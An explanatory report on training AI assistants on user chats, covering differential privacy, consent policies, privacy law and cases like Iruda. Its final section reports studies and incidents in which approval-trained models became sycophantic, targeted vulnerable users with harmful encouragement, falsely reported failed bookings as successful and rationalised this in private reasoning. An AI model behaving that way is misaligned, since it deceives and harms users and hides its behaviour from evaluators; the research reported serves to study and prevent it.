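DP training takes a lot of compute because every weight gets its own noise, and it takes a large batch to outweigh the total. Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma, which has about a billion weights, with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise setting, $\sigma$, of 0.61. If the clipping limit is 1, the noise across all the weights has a total length of about $0.61 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, or 19,000. The clipped gradients could add up to 518,000 if they all pointed the same way. With a batch of 1,000, they could add up to at most 1,000, and the same noise would be 19 times as long.

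Large batches need a lot of data and computation, which pushes developers towards smaller models. McKenna and colleagues measured this by training BERT models, which fill in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters. For a training run of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, they estimate that the best model has about 100 million parameters with differential privacy and about 10 billion without it.

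More computation doesn't always help. With data from 100 million people and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the improvement levels off at around $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To improve further, the developer needs data from more people or a weaker guarantee. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. They point out that for the same amount of computation, ordinary scaling laws would suggest a model of about 20 billion parameters.

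VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with DP from the start when Google released it in 2025. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia benchmark, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP, and 6% for GPT-2. On easy science questions it scored 52%, level with GPT-2 and below Gemma 3's 71%. Sinha and colleagues describe private models as roughly five years behind non-private ones. Gemma 3's newer training methods probably explain some of its lead, because VaultGemma used the previous generation's data and recipe.

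In return, VaultGemma showed no memorization, exact or approximate, when the researchers tested it on about a million training samples. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized a measurable share.

These results are for pre-training, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning as an open question. Differential privacy should be easier to achieve in post-training, because the model has already learned the language and often needs only modest changes. LoRA also helps because it leaves far fewer weights to add noise to. But private post-training protects only the data used in that stage. If Nadia's chats were already in an earlier version's training data, private fine-tuning would not erase them.

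Newer evidence suggests that standard quality measures can hide some of the damage from private fine-tuning. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Some covered AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. They then asked the model to write articles on given topics, and measured what share of its claims the original articles supported:

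| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, fine-tuning without DP raised accuracy by 4.8 points, but with DP at $\varepsilon = 16$ it raised accuracy by only 0.9. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics, although its training loss fell. On the science topics, the models fine-tuned with DP often had better perplexity than the one fine-tuned without it, but still made more false claims.

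DP is meant to cause some loss of this kind, since the model shouldn't learn a fact found in only one training example. But the private models replaced the missing facts with made-up ones. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. When human reviewers checked the better articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the claims from the model with an $\varepsilon$ of 16.

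I expect a smaller effect when developers use chats to teach an assistant how to answer rather than to teach it new facts. The experiment also used a small dataset, and private training improves with more data. But a user asking about palpitations on sertraline needs accurate facts, so a developer that adopted DP should check for false claims as well as general quality.

DP also reduces accuracy more on rare cases than on common ones, because it limits how high any example can score on Feldman's measure of memorization. If a model would get a rare case right 20% of the time without training on it, then with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, training on the only example of that case can raise this to at most about 54%, even if the example contains a perfect answer. Accuracy on common questions barely drops, because the model can learn the same answer from many people's chats.

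### DP in products

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known precedent for training on private messages with DP. Google has used user-level DP to train the small language models that suggest the next word. With federated learning, the phones calculate model updates from what their owners type and send Google those updates instead of the text. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* says that companies have successfully deployed user-level DP with their users' data.

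In some ways an assistant's developer has an easier job than Google. Phones are often off or offline, so Google can't freely choose whose data to include in each training step. Ganesh and Charles point out that a company with all the data in its own data centre can pick random users every time, which makes strong guarantees easier to prove. But an assistant's model is vastly larger than a keyboard's and has to do much more than guess the next word. DP also doesn't protect the original conversations the company stores.

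OpenAI and Anthropic describe detaching chats from accounts and filtering out personal details. Neither measure amounts to DP, because neither limits how much a chat can change the model. If a developer says it trains on chats with DP, users need to know $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the privacy unit, which training stages the guarantee covers, and whether it accounts for the total privacy loss across successive models. Without these details, "trained with differential privacy" could describe anything from an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for everything a person has ever typed to an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for each 1,024-token piece.

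### Secrets that several people know

Even user-level DP can fail to protect information about a user that appears in other people's messages, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* Suppose Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. User-level DP guarantees only that the model would be much the same without Alice's messages. Bob's message would still be in the data, so the model could learn about the divorce from it.

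Nadia's own messages are less of a problem. If she is the only person who tells the assistant about her mother's death, user-level DP protects her mother's privacy along with hers. But her husband might find the pills and ask the assistant what they are for, and her sister might ask whether their mother's heart condition runs in the family, which would put the secret in three people's data.

The protection weakens gradually as more people type the same secret. For a secret that $k$ people typed, the general bound is $k\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is 1 per user, a secret typed by three relatives has a bound of 3. An attacker's chance of guessing a six-digit code would still be at most about 20 in a million. The bound is useless for large groups, though. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked financial records that more than 300 journalists discussed in confidence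 for a year. They argue that a secret doesn't become less private because many people share it, and that DP provides no way to distinguish a widely shared secret from common knowledge.

Ideally, they would apply DP with each secret as the unit, but the developer would then have to know where every secret begins and ends. One of DP's main attractions is that developers don't have to decide this. They accept that training with DP is better for users than training without it, and object mainly to presenting it as a full guarantee of privacy.

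*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution by assigning each example to everyone it involves. An email belongs to its sender and all its recipients, so if Alice writes to Bob about his surgery, her message counts as his data too. The developer selects a subset of the emails in which nobody appears more than a set number of times, then runs DP-SGD with enough noise to hide all of any one person's emails. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, but a simple method that adds emails one at a time worked well in most of the paper's tests, though it favours emails that involve fewer people.

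The method works for email because the address lines show who is involved. A chat with an assistant is linked to only one account. Nadia's husband appears in her chat as "my husband", and no field in the log connects those words to his account. The developer would have to identify him from the text, which is itself an invasion of privacy.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what Brown and colleagues wanted. Its method gives each secret its own level of protection and limits how much training on the data can improve an attacker's chance of reconstructing it. The method doesn't hide that the secret exists. Compared with running DP-SGD on all the examples, choosing them so that no secret appears too often cut the noise to about an eighth and reduced the test loss by about 7.5%.

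They designed it for companies that train on their own files, such as a trading firm with confidential code, and say that other people's data needs the stronger protection of DP. The developer must also list the secrets and the examples that contain them, which they call perhaps the hardest part. For chats, software would have to recognize that Nadia's pills, her husband's question about them and her sister's question about their mother all belong to one family's private life.

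## Have users consented?

Filters and differential privacy reduce the harm that training on a chat can do, but a developer could use both and still lack the user's permission. Consent is usually considered valid only if users know what they are agreeing to, agree to that use in particular, can refuse without losing something they need, and can change their mind later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets similar conditions and also requires a clear act of agreement, which rules out pre-ticked boxes.

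By that standard, most users probably haven't consented to training, although people who saw a clear choice and left training on come fairly close.

### What the policies allowed in 2025

King and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of chatbot terms, covering Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers followed the links from each company's main privacy policy and opened new accounts to see which terms a user would meet on signing up. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law.

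They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default. The only evidence for Amazon was a notice in the chat window, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training. Amazon and Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI reserved the right to keep at least some chats indefinitely. Google deleted chats after 18 months unless the user chose another period or a reviewer had read them.

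The finding about children is weaker. King and colleagues say four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so for teenagers only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it because the companies stated no exception for children, and they contradict themselves about whether Amazon allowed under-18s to have accounts. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't accept under-18s as users.

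The study covers what companies permit themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do. But it is good evidence that users weren't well informed. Important facts were often missing from the main policy and appeared only in help pages, and most companies didn't email customers when those pages changed. Only Microsoft listed the kinds of identifiers it removed from chats before training.

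### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic used to be the exception. Its earlier policy ruled out training on chats unless the user opted in or reported the material, for example through feedback, or the company flagged the chat for a safety review. In August 2025, it announced that it would train on the chats of Free, Pro and Max users unless they opted out.

Existing Claude users saw a pop-up with a training switch and could put off the decision until 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The switch was on by default, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. New users also had to turn it off to opt out, according to *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* (Tom's Guide).

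Anthropic emailed its users, showed them the choice, and let those who refused keep the same service, which was much better than quietly editing a policy. But many people press "accept" just to get back to what they were doing, and because the switch is on by default, they count as having agreed. Anthropic can't tell them apart from users who thought about it and wanted to help.

Users who left the switch on also had their chats stored for five years instead of 30 days. A user who was happy to help train Claude but didn't want their chats kept that long could only delete them one by one or refuse training.

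Anthropic applied the new terms only to "new or resumed" chats. If Nadia had described her palpitations in July 2025, when Anthropic did not train on chats by default, and resumed the chat in November with a follow-up question, her July messages would presumably have become available for training too.

The new default didn't apply to business, government or education accounts, or to access through the API. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, because organizations generally get by default the privacy that individuals have to ask for. The new default applied even to individuals who paid for the Pro and Max plans.

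Refusing has never been absolute, since the exceptions for rated and flagged conversations were already in the earlier policy.

### The terms in late 2026

Training by default is now standard. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, describes a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which found that every major provider trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out. These are the terms at four of the largest developers:

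| Developer | How a user can refuse | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Turn off training, or use Temporary Chat | Train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply |
| Anthropic | Turn off training, or use an incognito chat | Train on rated conversations, and train safety models on flagged ones |
| Google | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Train on recent chats sent with feedback, and make anonymized data from chats to improve its services |
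| Meta | Fill in an objection form in the EU; no general setting in the US | Train on messages that someone else in a group shares with its AI |

Users give up the least by refusing at OpenAI and Anthropic, where they can keep their chat history and still turn off training. At Google, one setting controls both. Someone who turns off Keep Activity loses the saved history of new chats and can't connect Gemini to Gmail or Google Docs, so a person who relies on these features isn't entirely free to refuse.

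Americans have even less choice at Meta. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that they can't opt out of training if they use Meta's chatbot, and that an online form said to let them opt out was for reporting chatbot replies that contain someone's personal information. Europeans can use a form to object, but Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes it in one place as covering their "public data", so it's unclear whether an objection also covers private chats with Meta AI.

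Opting out can also take more than one step. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for sharing whole working environments for training, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. On 24 April 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, started training on what individual users of its Copilot coding assistant type and accept, unless they had already refused to share data for product improvement. Microsoft has a training opt-out for its general Copilot assistant.

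These settings have practical effects, as the leak of 53 user images from OpenAI showed.

Reading the terms once isn't enough, because they keep changing. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists revisions in January and July 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists another that took effect on 10 September. Most of these changes had little to do with training, but users had to read them to find that out.

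### What users know and expect

Surveys suggest that people confide in chatbots without understanding what may happen to their messages. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Yet in a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 Americans, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

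Christakis calls the evidence thin. These figures also come from different groups of people, and none directly measures how many users know that their chats can train a model. Still, a developer has to store a chat to train on it. If nearly half of people object to storage, users leaving a default setting on is weak evidence that they agree to training on their health questions.

Knowing about training in general may not be enough for consent either. Christakis says that at least two providers let a feedback click override a user's opt-out without warning, and recommends that they stop.

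### People who never agreed

Even a fully informed user cannot consent on behalf of the other people they describe, such as Nadia's husband and her late mother.

Developers mostly leave this problem to users. Google asks people to get permission before recording someone in a live conversation with Gemini, and to upload only content they have the rights to. Asking permission is reasonable for a video call, but few people would do it before typing a sentence about their husband, and Nadia was trying to keep her husband from finding out about her pills.

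Meta says it doesn't train on private messages between friends and family "unless you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI. It added this exception in March 2026, almost a year after it first published the announcement. Any member of a group chat can therefore make the others' messages available for training.

Anthropic has a separate Non-User Privacy Policy for people whose details appear in its training data. These people may have rights over that data, but they cannot use those rights unless they know the data exists. Nadia's husband would have to guess that he appears in a conversation he has never seen. Anthropic would then have to find him in it, although the chat never names him and the company has removed the link to Nadia's account.

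### The Iruda case

The clearest example of both problems is the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab. Its apps Textat and Science of Love analysed people's relationships from their conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service. Kim (2021) reports that Science of Love, a dating-advice app, had 2.3 million downloads, and that Scatter Lab had boasted of collecting 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations.

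From February 2020 to January 2021, the company used the messages to develop and run Iruda, a chatbot for Facebook users, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, played a young woman. In early January 2021, people complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. It also began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

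Choi reported at the time in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that Science of Love users protested that their private conversations seemed to have leaked. They demanded that Scatter Lab destroy the data. According to Asia Economy, the company promised to keep the data of people who objected out of the Iruda database, but insisted there was "no legal issue" with how it had obtained consent.

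The country's Personal Information Protection Commission disagreed. In April 2021 it found eight violations. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the case as the commission's first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people without removing or encrypting their personal details. Verdict reports that 200,000 of these people were children under 14, and that training data containing names had ended up on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

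Scatter Lab's users chose to give it their messages, but for dating advice. The company mentioned developing new services in its privacy policy and treated logging in as agreement to this. The commission didn't accept that as consent to build a chatbot. Training today's assistants on conversations is closer to what users signed up for, since they at least know they are talking to an AI system. But "improving our services" is about as vague as "developing new services", and it can cover anything from better grammar to a model that does research in the user's own field, the use that worried the biologist in the enzyme dispute.

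The other people in the KakaoTalk conversations had even less say, and may never have heard of Science of Love.

Iruda isn't good evidence about memorization. References to an "Iruda database" suggest that the chatbot picked its replies from stored messages. If so, it could repeat an address without having memorized it in training.

The penalties totaled 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used. Users also filed a class action. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on it in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

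### Withdrawing after training

A user who changes their mind can usually stop only future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when someone turns training off, the company stops using their new chats and leaves their stored ones out of later training runs, but it doesn't remove their data from finished models or from training that has already begun. OpenAI promises not to use new conversations, but its explanation doesn't mention the ones it has already collected.

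Suppose Nadia's chat enters a training run in January and she opts out in March. If the developer releases the model in May and retires it a year later, a model trained on her chat will have been in public use for a year after she opted out. Europeans also have a legal right to object to some uses of their data, but ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls this right largely theoretical once a model has trained on the data. Anthropic warns that users' rights over its training data are "limited" and that acting on requests to exercise them is complex.

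If a user withdraws consent for a chat, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, or to redo only post-training if the developer used the chat nowhere else. The developer would have to do this for each withdrawal or handle requests in batches. It would also have to retrain any reward model that used the chat and remove any artificial examples based on it. Most developers instead leave the data out when they train their next model.

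Developers could make withdrawal easier by planning for it. If a developer trained 20 separate modules, each on the conversations of a different twentieth of its users, it could remove a user's influence by retraining just one module, though each would have less data to learn from. King and colleagues point to language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let the owners of a dataset decide when the model may use it. That works well for a publisher with a large archive, but giving each of a billion users the same control would be much harder.

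Machine unlearning tries to remove the data's influence without full retraining. Ideally, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\big[U(\mathcal{A}(D), x) \in S\big] = \Pr\big[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x\}) \in S\big]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the original training method, $D$ is the data, $x$ is Nadia's chat, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. Unlearning should be as likely to produce any given model as training without her chat would have been.

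No known practical method achieves this for a large assistant. Most approximate methods train the model to give particular texts a low probability, or to answer as if it didn't know them. This can stop the model from reciting them. In the experiments on Enron addresses, unlearning stopped an attack that still worked after ordinary further training. But making a model less likely to repeat Nadia's words doesn't necessarily remove what it learned from them. The developer also has to find every copy of the text first. Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's data can make other people's easier to extract.

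Differential privacy also helps. If a developer trains with a small $\varepsilon$ and protects everything Nadia wrote as one unit, her chats hardly affect the model, so it comes close to satisfying the equation without any unlearning. A late withdrawal then matters much less, although this doesn't make the original training consensual.

### The law in Europe

Developers in Europe mostly don't claim that users have consented to training. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data on several other grounds, including their "legitimate interests". King and colleagues found that every company whose policies referred to the GDPR relied on legitimate interests.

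Google asks for consent before training on users' audio and Gemini Live recordings, which it doesn't use by default. It trains on typed chats by default, relying on legitimate interests. It's hard to see why Google should need consent to train on a recording of someone asking about the weather but not on Nadia's typed message about her heart.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that legitimate interests can justify training. But CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* stresses that developers can't treat this as the default legal basis. They have to pass a three-step test by identifying a genuine interest, showing that they need the data to pursue it, and showing that people's rights don't outweigh it.

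A developer could easily pass the first step for Nadia's chat, since better answers about palpitations are a worthwhile aim. The second step is harder to pass. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, artificial prompts worked almost as well as real ones, which suggests that developers could often do without real ones. The third step depends partly on what Nadia could reasonably have expected, and the surveys don't support the developer's case on that point.

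Her chat also includes health data, and the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. A developer that trains on millions of conversations will collect a lot of health data, however good its filters are.

The opinion also covers whether a trained model is itself personal data. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* reports that the EDPB rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must have an "insignificant" chance of revealing someone's data, whether an attacker extracts it directly or a user obtains it through ordinary queries. If a model doesn't meet this standard, the GDPR continues to apply to it after training.

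The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so the choice of test matters a great deal. For example, a model could pass a test that allows one attempt per text but fail one that allows a thousand.

The EDPB's opinion set out general criteria and left individual cases to the national regulators, so Meta overstates it in saying that it "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations".

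The European Commission has tried to make the rules clearer and looser. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the plan would have let companies rely on legitimate interests for AI training, subject to conditions, and narrowed the definition of personal data. A related provision would have created an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally.

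The member states opposed the new article on AI training, Article 88c, in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026. Agence Europe (2026) notes that the EDPB and its sister body had supported the idea if it came with safeguards. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the governments for removing it. Removing the article wouldn't ban training on chats, but developers would still have to pass the existing three-step test, with less certainty about the result.

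### Italy's case against OpenAI

European regulators have hardly tested any of this in court. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the Garante's accusations, including that OpenAI hadn't shown it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before training began. The others concerned unclear privacy information, the lack of age checks, an unreported data breach in March 2023 and a public information campaign that OpenAI hadn't carried out as ordered.

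The court annulled the whole fine on 18 March 2026. Its decision rested almost entirely on a procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains. Under the EU's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, so the court ruled that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), from OpenAI's law firm Wilson Sonsini, presents the ruling as a landmark victory.

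The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final decision of its kind that a European regulator had made.

### The law in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law, and Americans have no standard legal right to keep their chats out of training. California gives residents the right to see and delete their data and to limit some uses of sensitive information, but doesn't require companies to ask before collecting their data.

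In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, warned companies that they could break the law by quietly changing their terms to train AI on data they already hold. Anthropic's 2025 change doesn't appear to fit this description, since the company announced it and excluded old chats from training unless users resumed them. A developer that changed its terms without notice and then trained on its whole archive would be at much greater legal risk.

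The FTC can also require companies to delete algorithms as well as data, which is a stronger remedy than a fine. King and colleagues cite three cases in which it did so, against the photo app Everalbum, the company formerly called Weight Watchers and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. They found no such action against a large developer of language models.

### The case for training by default

Developers argue that training on real conversations benefits everyone. Anthropic says the data helps it improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and detect harmful content while flagging fewer harmless chats. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* adds that real conversations are more varied and teach a model colloquial phrases and local references. If only enthusiasts opted in, the assistant might work best for people like them.

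The published evidence supports these claims only weakly. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft's employees led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, but it gives no figures. Anthropic built competitive models for years while asking consumers to opt in, which counts against the idea that training by default is essential. It presumably changed its policy because it thought the extra data was valuable, but that doesn't show the data was necessary.

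Another argument is that users give their data in exchange for a free service. People often accept such bargains, as WildChat's users did. But this argument doesn't explain why Anthropic and GitHub apply the same default to individuals who pay.

The strongest argument that users have consented is that anyone who objects can opt out. This is a good defence against the charge of coercion, at least where users lose nothing by opting out, but a weaker one against the charge that they don't know about the training. King and colleagues point out that people rarely change defaults, especially when they can't see the effects. They also object to OpenAI's label for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing sound selfish.

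Critics can also argue that a click is the wrong test of whether a use of data is acceptable. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a colleague, even if she never signed anything, but not with her employer.

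Nadia disclosed her symptoms to get advice about her heart. Training passes them on to the developer's reviewers and perhaps, through a later model, to strangers. On this view, a switch in a settings menu doesn't make that appropriate. Yet the theory doesn't rule out all training on health chats. Hospitals have long learned from their patients' cases, and Nadia might well accept similar use of her chats if it led to better medical answers and nobody could trace them to her. The norms for talking to an AI system are still forming, so it's unclear which comparison people will eventually accept.

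Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising, quick deletion and very limited staff access. The assistant could still remember a user's medical history, but only within that mode. Developers would lose some of the conversations most useful for teaching a model about medicine. They could still ask users to share each conversation once the user had the answer and knew what the chat contained.

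## What behaviour does training on user approval select?

Training an assistant on user approval makes it do more of whatever users approve of. Much of that is good advice, but some is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

In an invented example, an assistant has two equally common ways of answering Nadia's opening message about her palpitations. One reassures her, and the other asks about medication and family history and suggests calling her prescriber. The reassuring reply gets approval from 62% of users and the questioning one from 55%.

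The RL objective given earlier rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the starting model. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To find the new probability of a reply, take the old one, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the reward $r$ is the share of users who approve and $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of reassurance by $e^{(0.62-0.55)/0.05} = e^{1.4}$, or about 4. An even split becomes roughly 80% to 20%. A weaker penalty makes the result more extreme:

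| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of reassuring replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 33 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1,097 | 99.9% |

At $\beta = 0.05$, overall approval rises only from 58.5% to 60.6%. A developer watching that figure could easily miss that the assistant now asks about medication in a fifth of its replies, down from half.

Rare behaviours grow more slowly at first. A style that starts at 1% of replies reaches only about 4% after one round. If the developer ran five rounds, each starting from the previous model, and users' tastes stayed the same, the style would reach about 92%.

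Real training only approximates this solution, and the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, a preference that looks just as mild can have a larger effect. If people choose the reassuring reply in 55% of comparisons, the scores differ by 0.2, and at $\beta = 0.05$ more than 98% of replies are reassuring.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training of this kind makes a behaviour more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's replies. Training therefore has very little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, and the danger is greatest where the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

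### Manipulating the few users who reward it

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can contain clues about the user. Training can therefore select for a manipulative style that most people dislike if the model uses it only on people who reward it, even though training would select against that style if the model used it on everyone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model with a version of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, instead of preference pairs. After each round, they repeated the process with new conversations from the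 updated model.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking, said they badly wanted to give in, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. In another, users asked for a flight or other booking, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. In the third, users asked for advice about a risky action, and in the fourth they asked about politics. The model learned harmful behaviour in all four within a few rounds of training. It encouraged people to drink, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, played down the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views.

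The researchers then made the drinking and gambling scenarios more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage their drinking or gambling, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The prompts included notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted vulnerable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. An assistant with a memory feature might have similar notes about its users.

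Averages hide this behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model gives harmful replies to all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful replies is 2%. That would still affect 20 million people on a service with a billion users. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful replies, and could mistake one or two for ordinary errors. Average satisfaction rises because the vulnerable users are pleased too. Standard tests also miss the behaviour because their prompts don't contain the clues that trigger it. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the model trained with 2% vulnerable users and the original model.

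Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose a harmful motive either. When the researchers asked the model to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The experiment used no real people, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so it can't show how common such users are. But it does show that models can learn harmful behaviour even when few users reward it. The same problems appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters, so they aren't peculiar to one small model. Real ratings are much scarcer and noisier than simulated ones, which would probably slow the learning.

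### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has run the closest thing to a controlled experiment on real users. People who chat with its assistant, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave different weights to predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

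| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain was small in absolute terms. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

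The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. In one example, a user said hello and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

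For someone like Nadia, who needed to be asked about her family history, the missing questions matter more than the goodbyes.

Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because only the differences between such scores matter. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means the baseline's reply would win about 56% of comparisons. The loss is modest but consistent, and the paper's claim to have maintained helpfulness and safety overstates how well the aggressive version did.

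Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the assistant for rightly refusing a request. A reward can therefore predict approval well and still contain little information about whether an answer is correct.

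### The GPT-4o update

A month before Han and colleagues' paper first appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

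By Sunday the company could see the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, different uses of memory, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

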